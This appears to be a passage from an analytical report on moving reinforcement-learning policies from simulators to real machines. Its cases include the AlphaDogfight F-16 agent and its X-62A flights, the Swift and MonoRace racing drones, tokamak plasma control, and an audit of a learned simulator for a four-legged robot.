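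Lockheed's developers suspect that their agent was cautious because of how they trained it. At normal health, fights ended so soon after the first hit that the agent got little practice at shooting, so the team multiplied the health of both aircraft by ten during part of the training. With that much health, one pass decides almost nothing, and it makes sense to preserve position for the next. The two finalists differed in many other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that changing only the damage rules can change which tactic an agent learns. The developers say that when their agent survived the first exchange, it usually gained the better position and kept it. The final might have gone the other way under different gun rules.

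### Exploit or sound tactic

Critics argued that the agent won by ignoring dangers that the simulator left out. The published rules list gunfire and low altitude as ways to lose, but not collision. The gun stops scoring at 500 feet, a distance that two aircraft closing at 1,500 feet per second cover in a third of a second. Even an aircraft that began a 9-g turn instantly would move only about 16 feet sideways in that time, half an F-16's wingspan. Two aircraft that held their aim until the gun stopped scoring would probably collide unless their paths were already slightly offset.

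Debris is another danger, because an attacker who destroys a target at close range may fly through the wreckage and lose an engine. The Center for Public Integrity gives this as a combat reason for keeping 500 feet away. DeMay and colleagues, who ran the contest, acknowledge that the agents' wins over experts had unrealistic features, including perfect information. Pope and colleagues go further and call nose-to-nose attacks infeasible where self-preservation is paramount. They had just lost to such attacks and were recommending their own agent as a safer wingman, but the attacks would still endanger the attacker.

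DARPA's program manager, Colonel Dan Javorsek, saw the same behavior as a reason to run the contest. The Aviationist's *Let’s Forget The Hype And Talk About The AI vs Human Pilot* (2020) quotes him saying that the agents routinely broke two training limits, which keep aircraft 500 feet apart and forbid gunshots from angles greater than 135 degrees (0 is directly behind the target and 180 is head on). Javorsek wanted AI to explore tactics that the Air Force rules out as too risky, and he didn't regard the limits as a guide to what works in combat.

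The Navy pilot in The War Zone partly agreed. He wrote that the goal when two fighters meet is to shoot first, but that safety rules prohibit head-on gun attacks in training, so pilots don't develop the habit. He still thought a head-on attack "would be a low probability shot" for a human, who has about three seconds to track the target, judge the shot and fire while avoiding a collision. He was more impressed by the agent's aim, its efficient use of speed and altitude, and its ability to hold a hard turn. C. W. Lemoine, a former F-16 pilot whose analysis The Aviationist summarizes, criticized Banger for passing up head-on shots.

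If Lemoine is right, some of the 5–0 margin came from Banger following peacetime rules in a simulator, where nobody could get hurt. Lenat's opponents made a similar mistake when they built sensible fleets. A pilot who had practiced in this simulator for a month would probably have taken the head-on shots and done better. That would have narrowed the margin without making the simulator any more like a real fight.

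The agent's flying and its shooting need separate judgments. Its turns and energy use depended on the flight model, JSBSim, which Pope and colleagues say experts generally consider very accurate for aerodynamics. The fifth fight is some evidence of flying skill, since the agent won a long turning fight after failing to get a quick kill. But the value of each shot depended on the gun cone, and neither Pope and colleagues nor DeMay and colleagues mention any comparison of that cone with real gunnery. The domain of validation may therefore have covered much of the flying, but probably not the shooting that decided most fights.

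How much the collision problem matters depends on the aircraft's intended use. For a crewed fighter, a tactic that often destroys both aircraft is unacceptable. The Aviationist says an air force might accept it for a cheap drone. It adds that an enemy could recover a crashed drone and study its software, so the air force would still have some reason to avoid losing drones. Even if collisions are acceptable, the drone still needs sensors good enough to aim and has to hit its target with real shells.

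Other gaps worked in the human's favor. Banger felt no acceleration, although the last fight involved a long turn at 9 g, which would exhaust a pilot in a real cockpit. The Navy pilot once held 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge and then went home for a nap. APL also gave Banger an icon pointing toward the agent when it was out of view and a flashing red warning when he was taking hits. But he lacked the noise and physical sensations that pilots rely on. Closing every gap at once would very likely make the quick head-on kills rarer, but it is hard to say whether it would shrink or increase the agent's margin.

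### From the simulator to the X-62A

Lockheed's team ran into a small transfer problem before any real flights. When they moved their agent to a different type of graphics processor, the same network with the same inputs gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million. At 50 decisions per second, these differences sometimes grew enough to change who won a fight. The team then rounded the agent's inputs and outputs during training so that it would behave consistently on both processors. The average win rate may have barely changed, but individual fights were very sensitive to tiny disturbances, and a real aircraft is subject to much larger ones.

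In December 2022, developers loaded AI agents into the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) names four teams that flew agents: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, APL and Shield AI, which had bought Heron in 2021. The program skipped a planned stage with smaller aircraft. A safety pilot was on board, and the opponents and weapons were simulated. The Aviationist later reported 12 flights over 16 days, a total that also covers agents from a separate Air Force program for long-range combat.

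Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, by then the program's manager, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". DARPA's announcement doesn't describe the differences or their size. The flights confirmed that the simulator differed from real flight and that the differences didn't make the aircraft unsafe to fly, but didn't show how much performance the agents lost.

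In 2023, the AI-controlled X-62A fought real, crewed F-16s. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. The team began with defensive maneuvers before moving to nose-to-nose attacks. Safety pilots could disconnect the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

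Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* differs on one detail, placing the 21 flights before the dogfights began. It reports that Hefron, citing classification, would not disclose who won, but said the agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation. Those simulations had lacked rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure, which the developers added before the live flights. Some of the earlier wins may have depended on turns that would have damaged a real F-16. Neither account gives a win rate after the rules were added.

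These flights are good evidence that a learned policy can safely control a fighter close to another aircraft, and that engineers can quickly adapt such a policy to a real machine. The team could modify an agent on a laptop beside the aircraft, and sometimes after takeoff. The flights offer no public evidence that the AI beat human pilots, let alone by the 5–0 margin. The results are secret, so the AI could have won or lost.

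The nose-to-nose flights also didn't repeat Heron's tactic. Kohler says the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour (1,760 feet per second), which is probably their closing speed. Under the 2020 rules, an attacker with perfect aim would have done only 0.11 damage by the time it reached 2,000 feet, about 16 percent of the damage from a full pass at that speed. Heron's agent did most of its damage at less than 2,000 feet, closer than the real aircraft came.

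When the agent moved from the simulator to a real aircraft, the X-62A, it still had perfect information about its opponent. Search (2025), an Air Force test pilot, explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the agent did not use sensors to find the other aircraft. It received "all requisite data from the adversary", which a real enemy would not provide. Search adds that the flights involved no contested environments, where an opponent might jam satellite navigation, for example. In 2024 Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A during a mock dogfight with a crewed F-16. His ride suggests that officials were confident in its safety, but it doesn't show how the agent would perform without the opponent's data.

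### Evading simulated missiles

The clearest attempt to study transfer itself was Have Remy, a project by Lockheed Martin and students at the Air Force Test Pilot School. The flights took place in autumn 2025, and Lockheed announced the project in February 2026. Participants told Aerospace America that the team trained dozens of agents to evade a surface-to-air missile in simple simulations with randomized conditions, reasoning that an agent that copes with many versions of the physics will also cope with the real one. The best agents moved up to more detailed simulators, and at least five flew on the X-62A in about half a dozen flights.

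The agents mostly rolled and pulled or weaved, as a pilot would, but sometimes they did things the pilots didn't recognize. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer, recalled that to turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats and ended in a dive. An odd maneuver of this kind had carried over from the simulator to the aircraft, so at least the airframe could fly it.

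But the missile was still a computer model, so the flights tested the model of the aircraft much more than the model of the missile. If the agent had learned to exploit a flaw in the missile model, the same trick could work just as well during the flight, because the simulated missile would have the same flaw. The flight would then closely match the simulation, even though a real missile might still hit the aircraft.

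Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) makes stronger claims, though about the company's own product. The company says the agents trained on billions of simulated missions, and that more than 100 test points in flight demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer". It also says the students gave feedback on new monitoring algorithms, which characterize how closely an agent reproduces its simulated performance in the real aircraft. That is the right comparison to make, but Lockheed published no measurements from the algorithms and no threshold for acceptable agreement.

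Wang, the fighter pilot Captain Young Wu and a Lockheed manager told Aerospace America that their method had transferred the agents from simulation to flight. They also said the project wasn't meant to test whether the agents avoided every missile, because escape was impossible in some scenarios. They describe a more modest result than Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026), in which the head of Lockheed's Skunk Works division describes an aircraft that responded to keep its pilot alive.

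Lockheed also says that its engineers could recreate an agent's real behavior in simulation and send an updated version to the aircraft within hours. This is a sensible way to improve a simulator, but under the Defense Department's rule on tuning data, only flights made after a correction would count toward validating the simulator. The Aviationist noted that Lockheed's release did not make clear whether the engineers repeated this cycle or went from training to flight only once.

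### Real sensors and ordinary F-16s

In April 2026, an AI agent flying the X-62A used live data from an infrared pod to intercept a real airborne target, in a test program called HAVE HEAT (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. This was a first step away from the supplied positions that the agents had relied on since 2020. But an intercept is easier than a dogfight, and Kohler doesn't say how many attempts failed or whether the target tried to escape.

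| Test | Aircraft | Opponent | Agent's information about the opponent | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, August 2020 | Simulated F-16 | Pilot in a virtual reality cockpit | Exact position, motion and health | Agent won 5–0 |
| X-62A, December 2022 | Real | Simulated aircraft | Supplied by the simulation | No score; some differences from simulation |
| X-62A, 2023 | Real | Crewed F-16s | Supplied by the opponent | Score classified; no safety takeover in the dogfights |
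| Have Remy, autumn 2025 | Real | Simulated missiles | Supplied by the simulation | Participants reported successful transfer; no figures |
| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | Real | Real airborne target | Live infrared data | 27 intercepts in eight flights |

AI control has also spread beyond the one experimental aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights by AI systems as routine and names combat beyond visual range as the next step. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who then managed the work at DARPA, said that "many hard questions remain" about how such agents would perform in real war and how far people could trust them. Beyond visual range, a pilot knows the enemy only through sensors and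 attacks with missiles. The agents will have to handle sensor errors that the 2020 simulator left out, and their training will depend heavily on how accurately engineers can model a missile.

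## Drone racing and fusion plasma: policies that worked outside the simulator

The F-16 flights produced no public score against human pilots, and the missile tests used simulated missiles. Drone racing avoids both problems because the race is the real task and anyone with a stopwatch can score it. A crash also risks only a small drone, not a pilot's life. In 2022 a policy trained in simulation beat three human champions in races between real drones. Another team used a simulator to train policies that controlled real fusion plasma. Both teams explained in detail how they dealt with their simulators' errors.

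### How Swift learned to race

Pilots in first-person-view drone racing watch video from the drone on a headset as they steer it through a series of gates, sometimes at over 100 km/h. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that races using only its onboard sensors and computer.

Swift carried a motion-tracking camera and an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. Its software combined their data to estimate where the drone was and how it was moving. This estimate drifted at high speed, so a neural network located the corners of the gates in the image, and the software used them with a map of the track to correct the drift. The policy, a small separate network, received the corrected estimate and the position of the next gate and output the total thrust and rates of rotation,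 the same kind of command that a human pilot sends.

In training, the policy earned reward for progress toward the next gate and for keeping that gate in view, and lost reward for crashing. It practiced for 100 million simulated steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. A policy trained only this way flies poorly on real hardware, so the team measured what the simulator got wrong:

1. They flew the first policy on the real track for three runs, about 50 seconds in all. An external motion-capture system told the policy exactly where the drone was and recorded its true path.
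2. They compared Swift's own position estimates with the true path. The errors varied randomly, so the team fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that can generate many plausible patterns of error.
3. They compared the drone's real accelerations with the simulator's predictions. These errors were mostly repeatable. To correct the simulator at any moment, the team used the errors from the five most similar moments in the recordings.
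4. They added both corrections to the simulator and trained the policy for another 20 million steps. The new policy then flew without motion capture.

The corrections came from places and speeds that the first policy had reached, but the retrained policy might have reached different ones. The team therefore recorded the second policy's errors and trained a third. In simulation, the second and third policies' lap times differed by about 0.02 seconds, so one round of correction seems to have been enough for this track.

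### The races and the ablations

A professional pilot designed the track, which had seven gates and a 75-meter lap. The human pilots practiced on it for a week and flew drones with the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift's. The first drone to complete three laps won. Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, the 2019 Drone Racing League world champion, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta, a two-time winner of the MultiGP world cup, and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper, a three-time Swiss champion.

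Swift won 15 of its 25 races. A drone only as good as its opponents would do at least that well about 21 percent of the time, so the wins alone are weak evidence that Swift was better. The lap times are stronger evidence. Over hundreds of laps, Swift was faster on average and more consistent than any of the pilots, although the pilots didn't push for speed on every lap. Its fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human one. Eight of its ten losses involved a collision, four with a gate and four with the other drone. In the other two, it was slower.

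The races show at least that a policy trained in a simulator could fly a real drone at champion level. Under the Defense Department's rule on tuning data, the 50 seconds of flight used for the corrections couldn't also validate the simulator. The races were separate evidence, but they took place on the same track, so the domain of validation was narrow.

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested how much the corrections mattered by comparing Swift with three other controllers in simulators of varying realism. The others were an uncorrected policy, a policy trained on randomized physics and sensor readings, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. With simple physics and perfect knowledge of the drone's position, all four completed the track, and the conventional controller had the fastest lap. When the team added realistic aerodynamics or realistic sensor errors,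 Swift slowed down slightly and the other three failed to complete a lap. Choosing a controller by lap time in the simplest simulator would therefore have meant choosing one that couldn't finish in the more realistic ones.

This test favored Swift, which had trained on the same model of sensor errors used in the test. The rivals got further around the track once the team gave them that model too, but Swift was still the only one that completed it reliably.

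Swift also had weaknesses that the ablations didn't cover. It relied on the track looking as it had during training, so a change in lighting could make it fail. It wasn't trained to recover from a crash, whereas the human pilots could hit something at full speed and keep flying if the drone still worked. It had no information about its opponent, so it couldn't slow down to protect a lead.

### Skill, reaction time and sensors

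Swift took about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, while expert pilots take about 220. At 20 meters per second, a drone travels 0.8 meters in 40 milliseconds and 4.4 meters in 220. Swift also had an inertial sensor, whereas the pilots sat on the ground and couldn't feel the drone accelerate. The pilots' one advantage was a faster camera, which delivered 120 images per second compared with 30 for Swift's.

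Swift left the starting podium 120 milliseconds before the human pilots on average, which is about a quarter of its half-second lead in the fastest race. Much of the rest came from tight turns, especially the split S, a half-loop down through two gates. The humans were faster at the beginning and end of that maneuver but slower overall. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that Swift optimized over a longer stretch of track, while human pilots plan only about one gate ahead, which would mean that part of its margin came from skill at choosing a path.

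Swift's margin can't be divided exactly between reaction speed and path choice, because quick reactions also make tight turns safer to attempt. A fairer test of path choice would be to delay Swift's commands by 180 milliseconds, retrain it with that delay, and race it again.

Swift's advantage in reaction time is real, even if it seems unfair. It isn't a simulator artifact, because it came from Swift's actual camera and computer in a real race, and it would be just as useful in the next one. The dogfighting agent's exact knowledge of its opponent, by contrast, came from the simulator. Whether Swift's margin comes from planning or latency doesn't matter for predicting which drone will win, but it matters a lot to a pilot who hopes to win by copying Swift's path.

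### Racing in Abu Dhabi

Swift's developers ran their own races on their own track, but in April 2025, independent organizers in Abu Dhabi supplied the drones, built the course and banned motion capture. Each autonomous drone had a single forward-facing camera and an inertial sensor, which TU Delft pointed out is closer to how human pilots fly. The university's system, MonoRace, won. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system beat three former world champions in consecutive knockout races and reached 28 meters per second, or about 100 km/h. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) describes another team's system, which reached only 43 km/h in the main time trial, so the supplied hardware didn't guarantee a fast drone.

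MonoRace's victories were less clear than they sound. None of its three human opponents finished his race, and MonoRace has no finishing time in the final either, so it presumably won by getting further. It finished its semifinal in 16.59 seconds, while the fastest human time in the knockout was 19.14 seconds, in a heat between two humans. In the other heats that a human won, the opponent didn't finish, so the winner may have slowed down to be safe.

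In MonoRace, real completion times closely matched the simulated averages, but simulated crash rates were a worse guide because the simulator didn't accurately model errors in the drone's estimates from camera images. In some tight turns, the accelerometer also hit its 16 g limit and gave wildly wrong readings, which caused several crashes before the team found a workaround. Loose camera cables corrupted up to three-quarters of the images on some flights. The simulator could therefore be accredited for predicting completion times but not for predicting how often the drone would finish.

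A human won the next championship, in January 2026. City AM's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), a release from the organizers, reports that MinChan Kim beat a drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) 5–4, after the drone struck a gate in the last race. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes how Kim often let the AI take an early lead, flew cleanly, and waited for it to crash. A TII researcher blamed sensitivity to lighting and the inability to recover from a crash, problems that Swift also had in 2022. Turbulence from nearby drones could also upset the sensors. She said the team had trained with disturbances, but sometimes "you only discover the problems after the flight".

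A best-of-nine match gives a human time to learn an opponent's habits and rewards reliability more than a single knockout race. The TII drone was also a different system from MonoRace. So the 5–4 score doesn't overturn the 2025 result, but it suggests that the best humans and the best autonomous drones were still close in January 2026, with the AI faster and the human better at finishing races.

The AI Grand Prix, a newer contest between AI teams, uses simulation to choose which teams fly real drones. Georgia Tech's *Woodruff School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition* reports that about 3,000 teams entered the virtual rounds. Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* reports that fifteen reached a physical semifinal in California in September 2026. One team launched its drone at full speed and hit the first gate. A Czech team, whose drone found each gate and flew through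 it carefully before looking for the next, came ninth and qualified for the final.

### Controlling plasma in a tokamak

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine for fusion research. It uses magnetic fields to keep plasma, a gas so hot that electrons separate from its atoms, away from the walls. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained policies for TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland. A conventional design uses several controllers, which engineers have to rework for each new plasma shape. The team, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, replaced these with one neural network. The network took in about 90 magnetic and electrical measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times per second.

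The fusion case is evidence about transfer from the simulator to the real machine. It isn't evidence of superhuman skill, because nobody can steer plasma by hand at the controller's speed and so there was no human champion to compare it with.

The simulator, called FGE, calculates the currents in the coils and in the metal of the vessel. For the plasma itself, it assumes that magnetic force balances pressure at every moment:

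J × B = ∇p

Here J is the density of the electric current, B is the magnetic field, and ∇p is the change in pressure from place to place. FGE doesn't model how heat and current spread through the plasma. Instead, it describes their distribution with simple curves set by a few adjustable numbers. Even this simplified model was slow to compute, so the team ran 5,000 copies of it at once, and training usually took one to three days.

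The developers knew that the simulator was inaccurate in certain regions. They trained the policy to avoid those regions by giving it low rewards there or ending the simulated run with a large penalty, a technique they call learned-region avoidance. They also ended runs this way to enforce operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil.

TCV's power supplies, for example, can get stuck and deliver no current for a while if the controller asks for too little voltage when the current in a coil reverses direction. The team avoided having to simulate this fault by penalizing currents near zero. The policy learned to raise the voltage as it reversed a coil's current, which kept the real supplies from getting stuck.

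In each experiment, a conventional controller created the plasma and then handed control to the policy, which ran on the real machine with no further training. In a first test, the team aimed to keep the plasma's total current within 5 kiloamperes (kA) of its target and its boundary within 2 centimeters.

| Plasma | Why researchers want it | Typical current error | Typical boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
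| First test, with changes of current, height and shape | Checks the basic tasks of control | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Highly elongated | Holds heat better, but tends to shift vertically | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Shape proposed for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | Prepares for a larger machine | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| Negative triangularity, a reversed D shape | Holds heat well without a steep pressure drop at the edge | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
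| Snowflake | Spreads the exhaust over more of the wall | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

The team also held two separate "droplets" of plasma in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds planned. Degrave and colleagues think conventional methods could probably do this too, but only with much more engineering work. When the reward covered only the plasma's position and current, the policy made the plasma rounder, which removed the vertical instability. Nobody had specified this strategy, but it relied on physics that the simulator models well.

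One weakness of these results is that no instrument directly measures the plasma's boundary. The team calculated it afterwards from magnetic readings, using a program that assumes the same force balance as the simulator, so an error in that assumption could affect both. But the program's boundaries usually agree with camera images to about 1 centimeter, and a camera also recorded the two droplets. The boundary errors in the table are therefore not much larger than the uncertainty in the calculated boundary.

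The figures come from individual experiments and don't show how often a policy would fail. One repeat, without the extra heating, gave similar results. Degrave and colleagues warn that their policies may still allow disruptions, which are sudden losses of plasma control, and recommend a backup system for any machine that can't tolerate them.

Other groups have since taken up the approach. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a policy for a tokamak in San Diego. The policy also works from raw magnetic readings but was trained in a different simulator. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) cites a demonstration on DIII-D published in 2026 and adds a neural-network method for shape control on Britain's MAST Upgrade. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma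 tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, applied reinforcement learning to an instability that can ruin the plasma's confinement. At TCV, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, worked on shutting the plasma down safely, using "predict-first" experiments much like the Defense Department's cycle of simulated predictions and live tests.

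### Four ways to help a policy transfer

The two teams and their successors used four main methods. A single equation helps to compare them. Let s be the current state of the real system, a the action, and s′ the next state. Then

s′ = f(s, a; θ) + δ(s, a)

where f is the simulator's prediction, θ stands for its adjustable numbers (such as mass or drag), and δ is whatever the simulator still gets wrong.

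To fit a simulator's parameters, engineers record the real system's states and actions, then search for the parameter values that bring the simulator's predictions closest to what happened. Swift's developers did this for drag, the battery and the motor controller, and could predict individual motor commands to within 1 percent. Degrave and colleagues measured the delays in TCV's sensors and power supplies in a similar way. Fitting works well when the simulator's equations are correct and only the parameter values are wrong.

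If one of a simulator's equations is wrong, fitting the simulator to real data can hide the error. Suppose a simulator makes drag proportional to speed, while real drag grows with the square of speed. If engineers fit the simulator to flights at 10 meters per second, it will give the right drag at that speed but only a third of the real drag at 30. A policy rewarded for speed will learn to fly at the high speeds where this error helps it.

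Engineers can estimate the residual δ from data and add it to the simulator, as Swift's team did with 50 seconds of flight data. This can correct for effects that nobody knows how to write as an equation, but only in states that the data covers. Swift's method always uses the five nearest examples, however far away they are, so it produces a correction for an unfamiliar state even when it has no relevant data. The residual is also specific to one drone, track and set of sensors, so engineers have to measure it again when any of these changes.

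In **domain randomization**, the developers draw a new θ for each training run, and the policy learns to do well on average across all the values drawn. The method suits quantities that are uncertain or vary from day to day. Degrave and colleagues randomized the plasma's resistance and two other properties within ranges taken from past experiments. Randomization also reduces selection for favorable errors, because a trick that works only at one exact value of drag will fail in most training runs.

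The MonoRace team randomized most of the drone's physical parameters by 40 to 50 percent for most of its policies. Swift's team didn't randomize the physics, which makes sense because it had motion capture to measure its errors and the Abu Dhabi teams didn't. On MonoRace's fastest lap, some measured forces differed from the simulator's standard values by more than 30 percent, but the drone kept flying.

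Too much randomization can make a policy needlessly cautious. MonoRace's fastest policy was trained with narrower randomization ranges for several parameters than its slowest, although their rewards also differed. *AgilePE* (2026), a paper on drones that chase each other, cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that accurate parameter fitting was essential and indiscriminate randomization could make performance worse. Many developers now combine fitting and randomization. *E2E-Fly* (2026), for example, uses both, along with noise models and compensation for delays.

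Randomization can't correct for an effect that every version of the simulator omits. Varying the width of the gun cone in the AlphaDogfight Trials wouldn't have taught an agent to avoid collisions, because no version would have penalized them. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of mismatch, where no setting of θ reproduces reality. A robot arm trained in simulation to push a puck failed in all six real trials. The researchers then used the simulator to train policies for an easier task, touching and moving the puck in many ways. Those policies collected varied data on the real robot, and a policy that learned from the data succeeded in all six trials.

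**Avoiding poorly modeled regions.** The TCV team used penalties and stopping conditions to keep the policy away from states where δ is large, without correcting δ itself. The simulation lemma explains why this helps, since it depends on the average error over the states that the policy visits. This method can handle faults that would be very hard to simulate, such as the sticking power supplies.

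But somebody has to know where the bad regions are. The brake designs that exploited a numerical overflow were in a region nobody had thought to forbid. The penalty may also rule out good strategies that pass through a forbidden region. And if every simulated run ends at the border of a forbidden region, the policy never practices getting back out. A real disturbance could push the plasma across that border, into a situation the policy has never seen.

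### When a simple simulator transfers better

A more detailed simulator does not always produce policies that transfer better. In *Unlocking the Potential of Simulators*, Antonova and Cruciani (2017) wanted a Baxter robot to rotate a tool held loosely between its fingers by swinging its arm and adjusting its grip. Policies trained in V-REP, a general simulator with a reputation for high fidelity, failed completely on the real robot, swinging the tool in random directions and dropping it.

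The researchers then wrote a simple simulator that treated the gripper and tool as two rigid links moving in a plane. They added up to 10 percent noise to the friction and up to 10 percent random delay to the robot's movements. A policy trained in this simulator succeeded in about 93 percent of 30 trials on the real robot. With a second tool, whose friction they had never measured, it succeeded in about 83 percent of trials.

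V-REP failed because it modeled the robot's control as nearly instant and precise, and detail elsewhere in the simulator couldn't make up for that. Baxter is a fairly cheap robot built to be safe around people, and its arm responds late and inexactly. A policy that times each swing for an arm that responds perfectly will mistime every swing on an arm that lags.

The experiment shows that a simulator's overall level of detail is a poor guide to whether policies trained in it will transfer. It doesn't show that simplicity is good in itself, because the two simulators differed in several ways and adding realistic delays to V-REP might have fixed it. FGE left out much of the physics inside a plasma, and MonoRace's developers described their own simulator as simplified, yet policies trained in both worked on real machines. In both cases the developers had modeled how the hardware would respond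 to the policy's commands and had varied the quantities they were unsure of.

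## Learned simulators: a walking robot and two driving models

Swift's developers wrote their drone's physics as equations and used recorded flights only to correct them. A world model is a simulator learned from recorded data instead of written as equations. It is usually a neural network that predicts what happens next from the recent past and a proposed action. During training, an algorithm compares each prediction with what followed in the recording and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. To simulate more than one step, developers feed each prediction back in as the next input. An early mistake in this process, called a rollout, affects every later prediction.

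Developers train policies in world models and then move them to real machines, as *World-Gymnast* (2026) did with robot arms. They also judge finished policies by counting how often they succeed inside the model. Both uses save a lot of engineering, because nobody has to work out the friction in every joint. But the model learns from recordings, which contain only what the machine happened to do.

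### An audit of a walking robot's simulator

ANYmal D is a four-legged robot with 12 motorized joints. In 2025 Li, Krause and Hutter published the Robotic World Model, a network that predicts the robot's motion, and a follow-up that trains walking policies from recorded data alone. They released their code, one trained network and one recording. Singh rebuilt the network in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) and confirmed that its outputs matched the original's exactly. Singh then trained new versions on the recording and used them as simulators to train policies.

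The rebuilt simulators were fairly accurate on parts of the recording that Singh had kept out of training. Over two seconds, their predicted joint angles were off by about 3.4 degrees. They predicted the robot's position less well, with an error of 0.51 meters over 1.5 meters of travel, which was worse than the 0.45-meter error from assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity.

Policies from three of the rebuilt simulators earned imagined returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, while a policy from the released network earned 2.07. In the physics test, those three policies fell in all 80 episodes and the released network's policy fell in 10 percent, so choosing the policy with the highest imagined return would have meant choosing one that fell every time.

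"Physics" here means the physics engine MuJoCo. Singh built a model of ANYmal D in it from the manufacturer's description and fitted the model's friction and motors to the recording. Nothing ran on hardware. The recording also came from a simulator, since every joint speed and command in it drops to exactly zero at each reset. The audit therefore tested transfer from a learned simulator to a hand-built one.

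The hand-built model probably doesn't explain the falls, though it could be at fault. A walking policy that the original team had released fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in that model. The policy trained in the released network also faced the change of physics, and it usually stayed upright.

### What the recording left out

The recording has 10,000 rows, or 200 seconds of trotting on flat ground, and none shows a fall. The part of the network that predicts when an episode ends therefore had no falls to learn from. In the rebuilt single-network simulators, at most one of 512 imagined episodes (0.2 percent) ended in a fall. When Singh gave them the true history just before real falls, they predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in 0 to 12 percent of cases.

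A policy that trains in such a simulator loses almost nothing by moving recklessly. The failed policies strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as the original team's policy did, and the policy from the released network strayed 1.9 times as far. Unlike Swift's drone simulator, a fully learned simulator has no equations to use outside its data. The recording also covered only 21 instructions for speed and turning rate, and just 12.8 percent of the instructions given to the policies in training were close to one of them.

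It is less clear why the released network did better. Its developers report training it on 6 million transitions (steps from one state to the next), while Singh's rebuilt versions had 7,991. The released network also makes five predictions at once and subtracts their disagreement from the reward, which steers a policy away from unfamiliar states. The fusion team's penalties had a similar purpose, but people had to identify the bad regions in advance.

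The released network wasn't good at predicting falls, since it missed all eight of its own policy's falls that Singh checked. The penalty wasn't enough either, because when Singh rebuilt the network with five predictions, one policy stood still and another fell in every episode. The original training data may explain the difference, but they aren't public.

The disagreement also understates how wrong the simulator is, although it ranks errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps (1 would be a perfect ranking). Only 4.6 percent of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68 percent for a calibrated estimate. To cover 68 percent, Singh would have had to multiply the estimate by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after 100. Because the shortfall grows with the number of steps, no single penalty weight can correct for it.

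### Better predictions, worse walking

The audit shows that checking a world model only one step ahead, as developers often do, can be misleading. Singh compared networks trained to predict each step from the true previous state with networks trained on their own eight-step rollouts. The one-step networks had 10 percent less error after one step, but twice as much after 100 steps and five times as much after 368. They had not been trained on inputs containing their own errors, so small errors grew. A validation test should therefore last at least as long as the rollouts that the policy will train on.

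But longer tests weren't enough to identify a useful simulator. Singh generated 6 million transitions in MuJoCo, a quarter of them from earlier policies, many of which often fell. One network trained on these data predicted the physics better than the released network at 1, 8 and 100 steps. Yet the original team's walking policy fell in 39 percent of episodes inside this network, while it never fell inside the released one.

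Singh trained policies in a version of this network that had half as much training. The policies learned to end each imagined episode after one step because the disagreement penalty outweighed any reward for walking. Singh attributes part of the failure to design mistakes, including too little training, so the experiment doesn't rule out that more data would help.

In a more controlled experiment, Singh started from the released network and adjusted it slightly to fit the MuJoCo data. All 18 adjusted copies predicted the physics better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 of them produced policies that failed to walk. At the original learning rate, 20 small updates were enough to cause this failure. At each prediction distance, the three copies with the lowest error were all among the 13 that failed.

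Singh doesn't know why the robot walked worse when the predictions were better. Perhaps the five predictions disagreed more after the adjustment, and the penalty then took too much away from the reward for walking.

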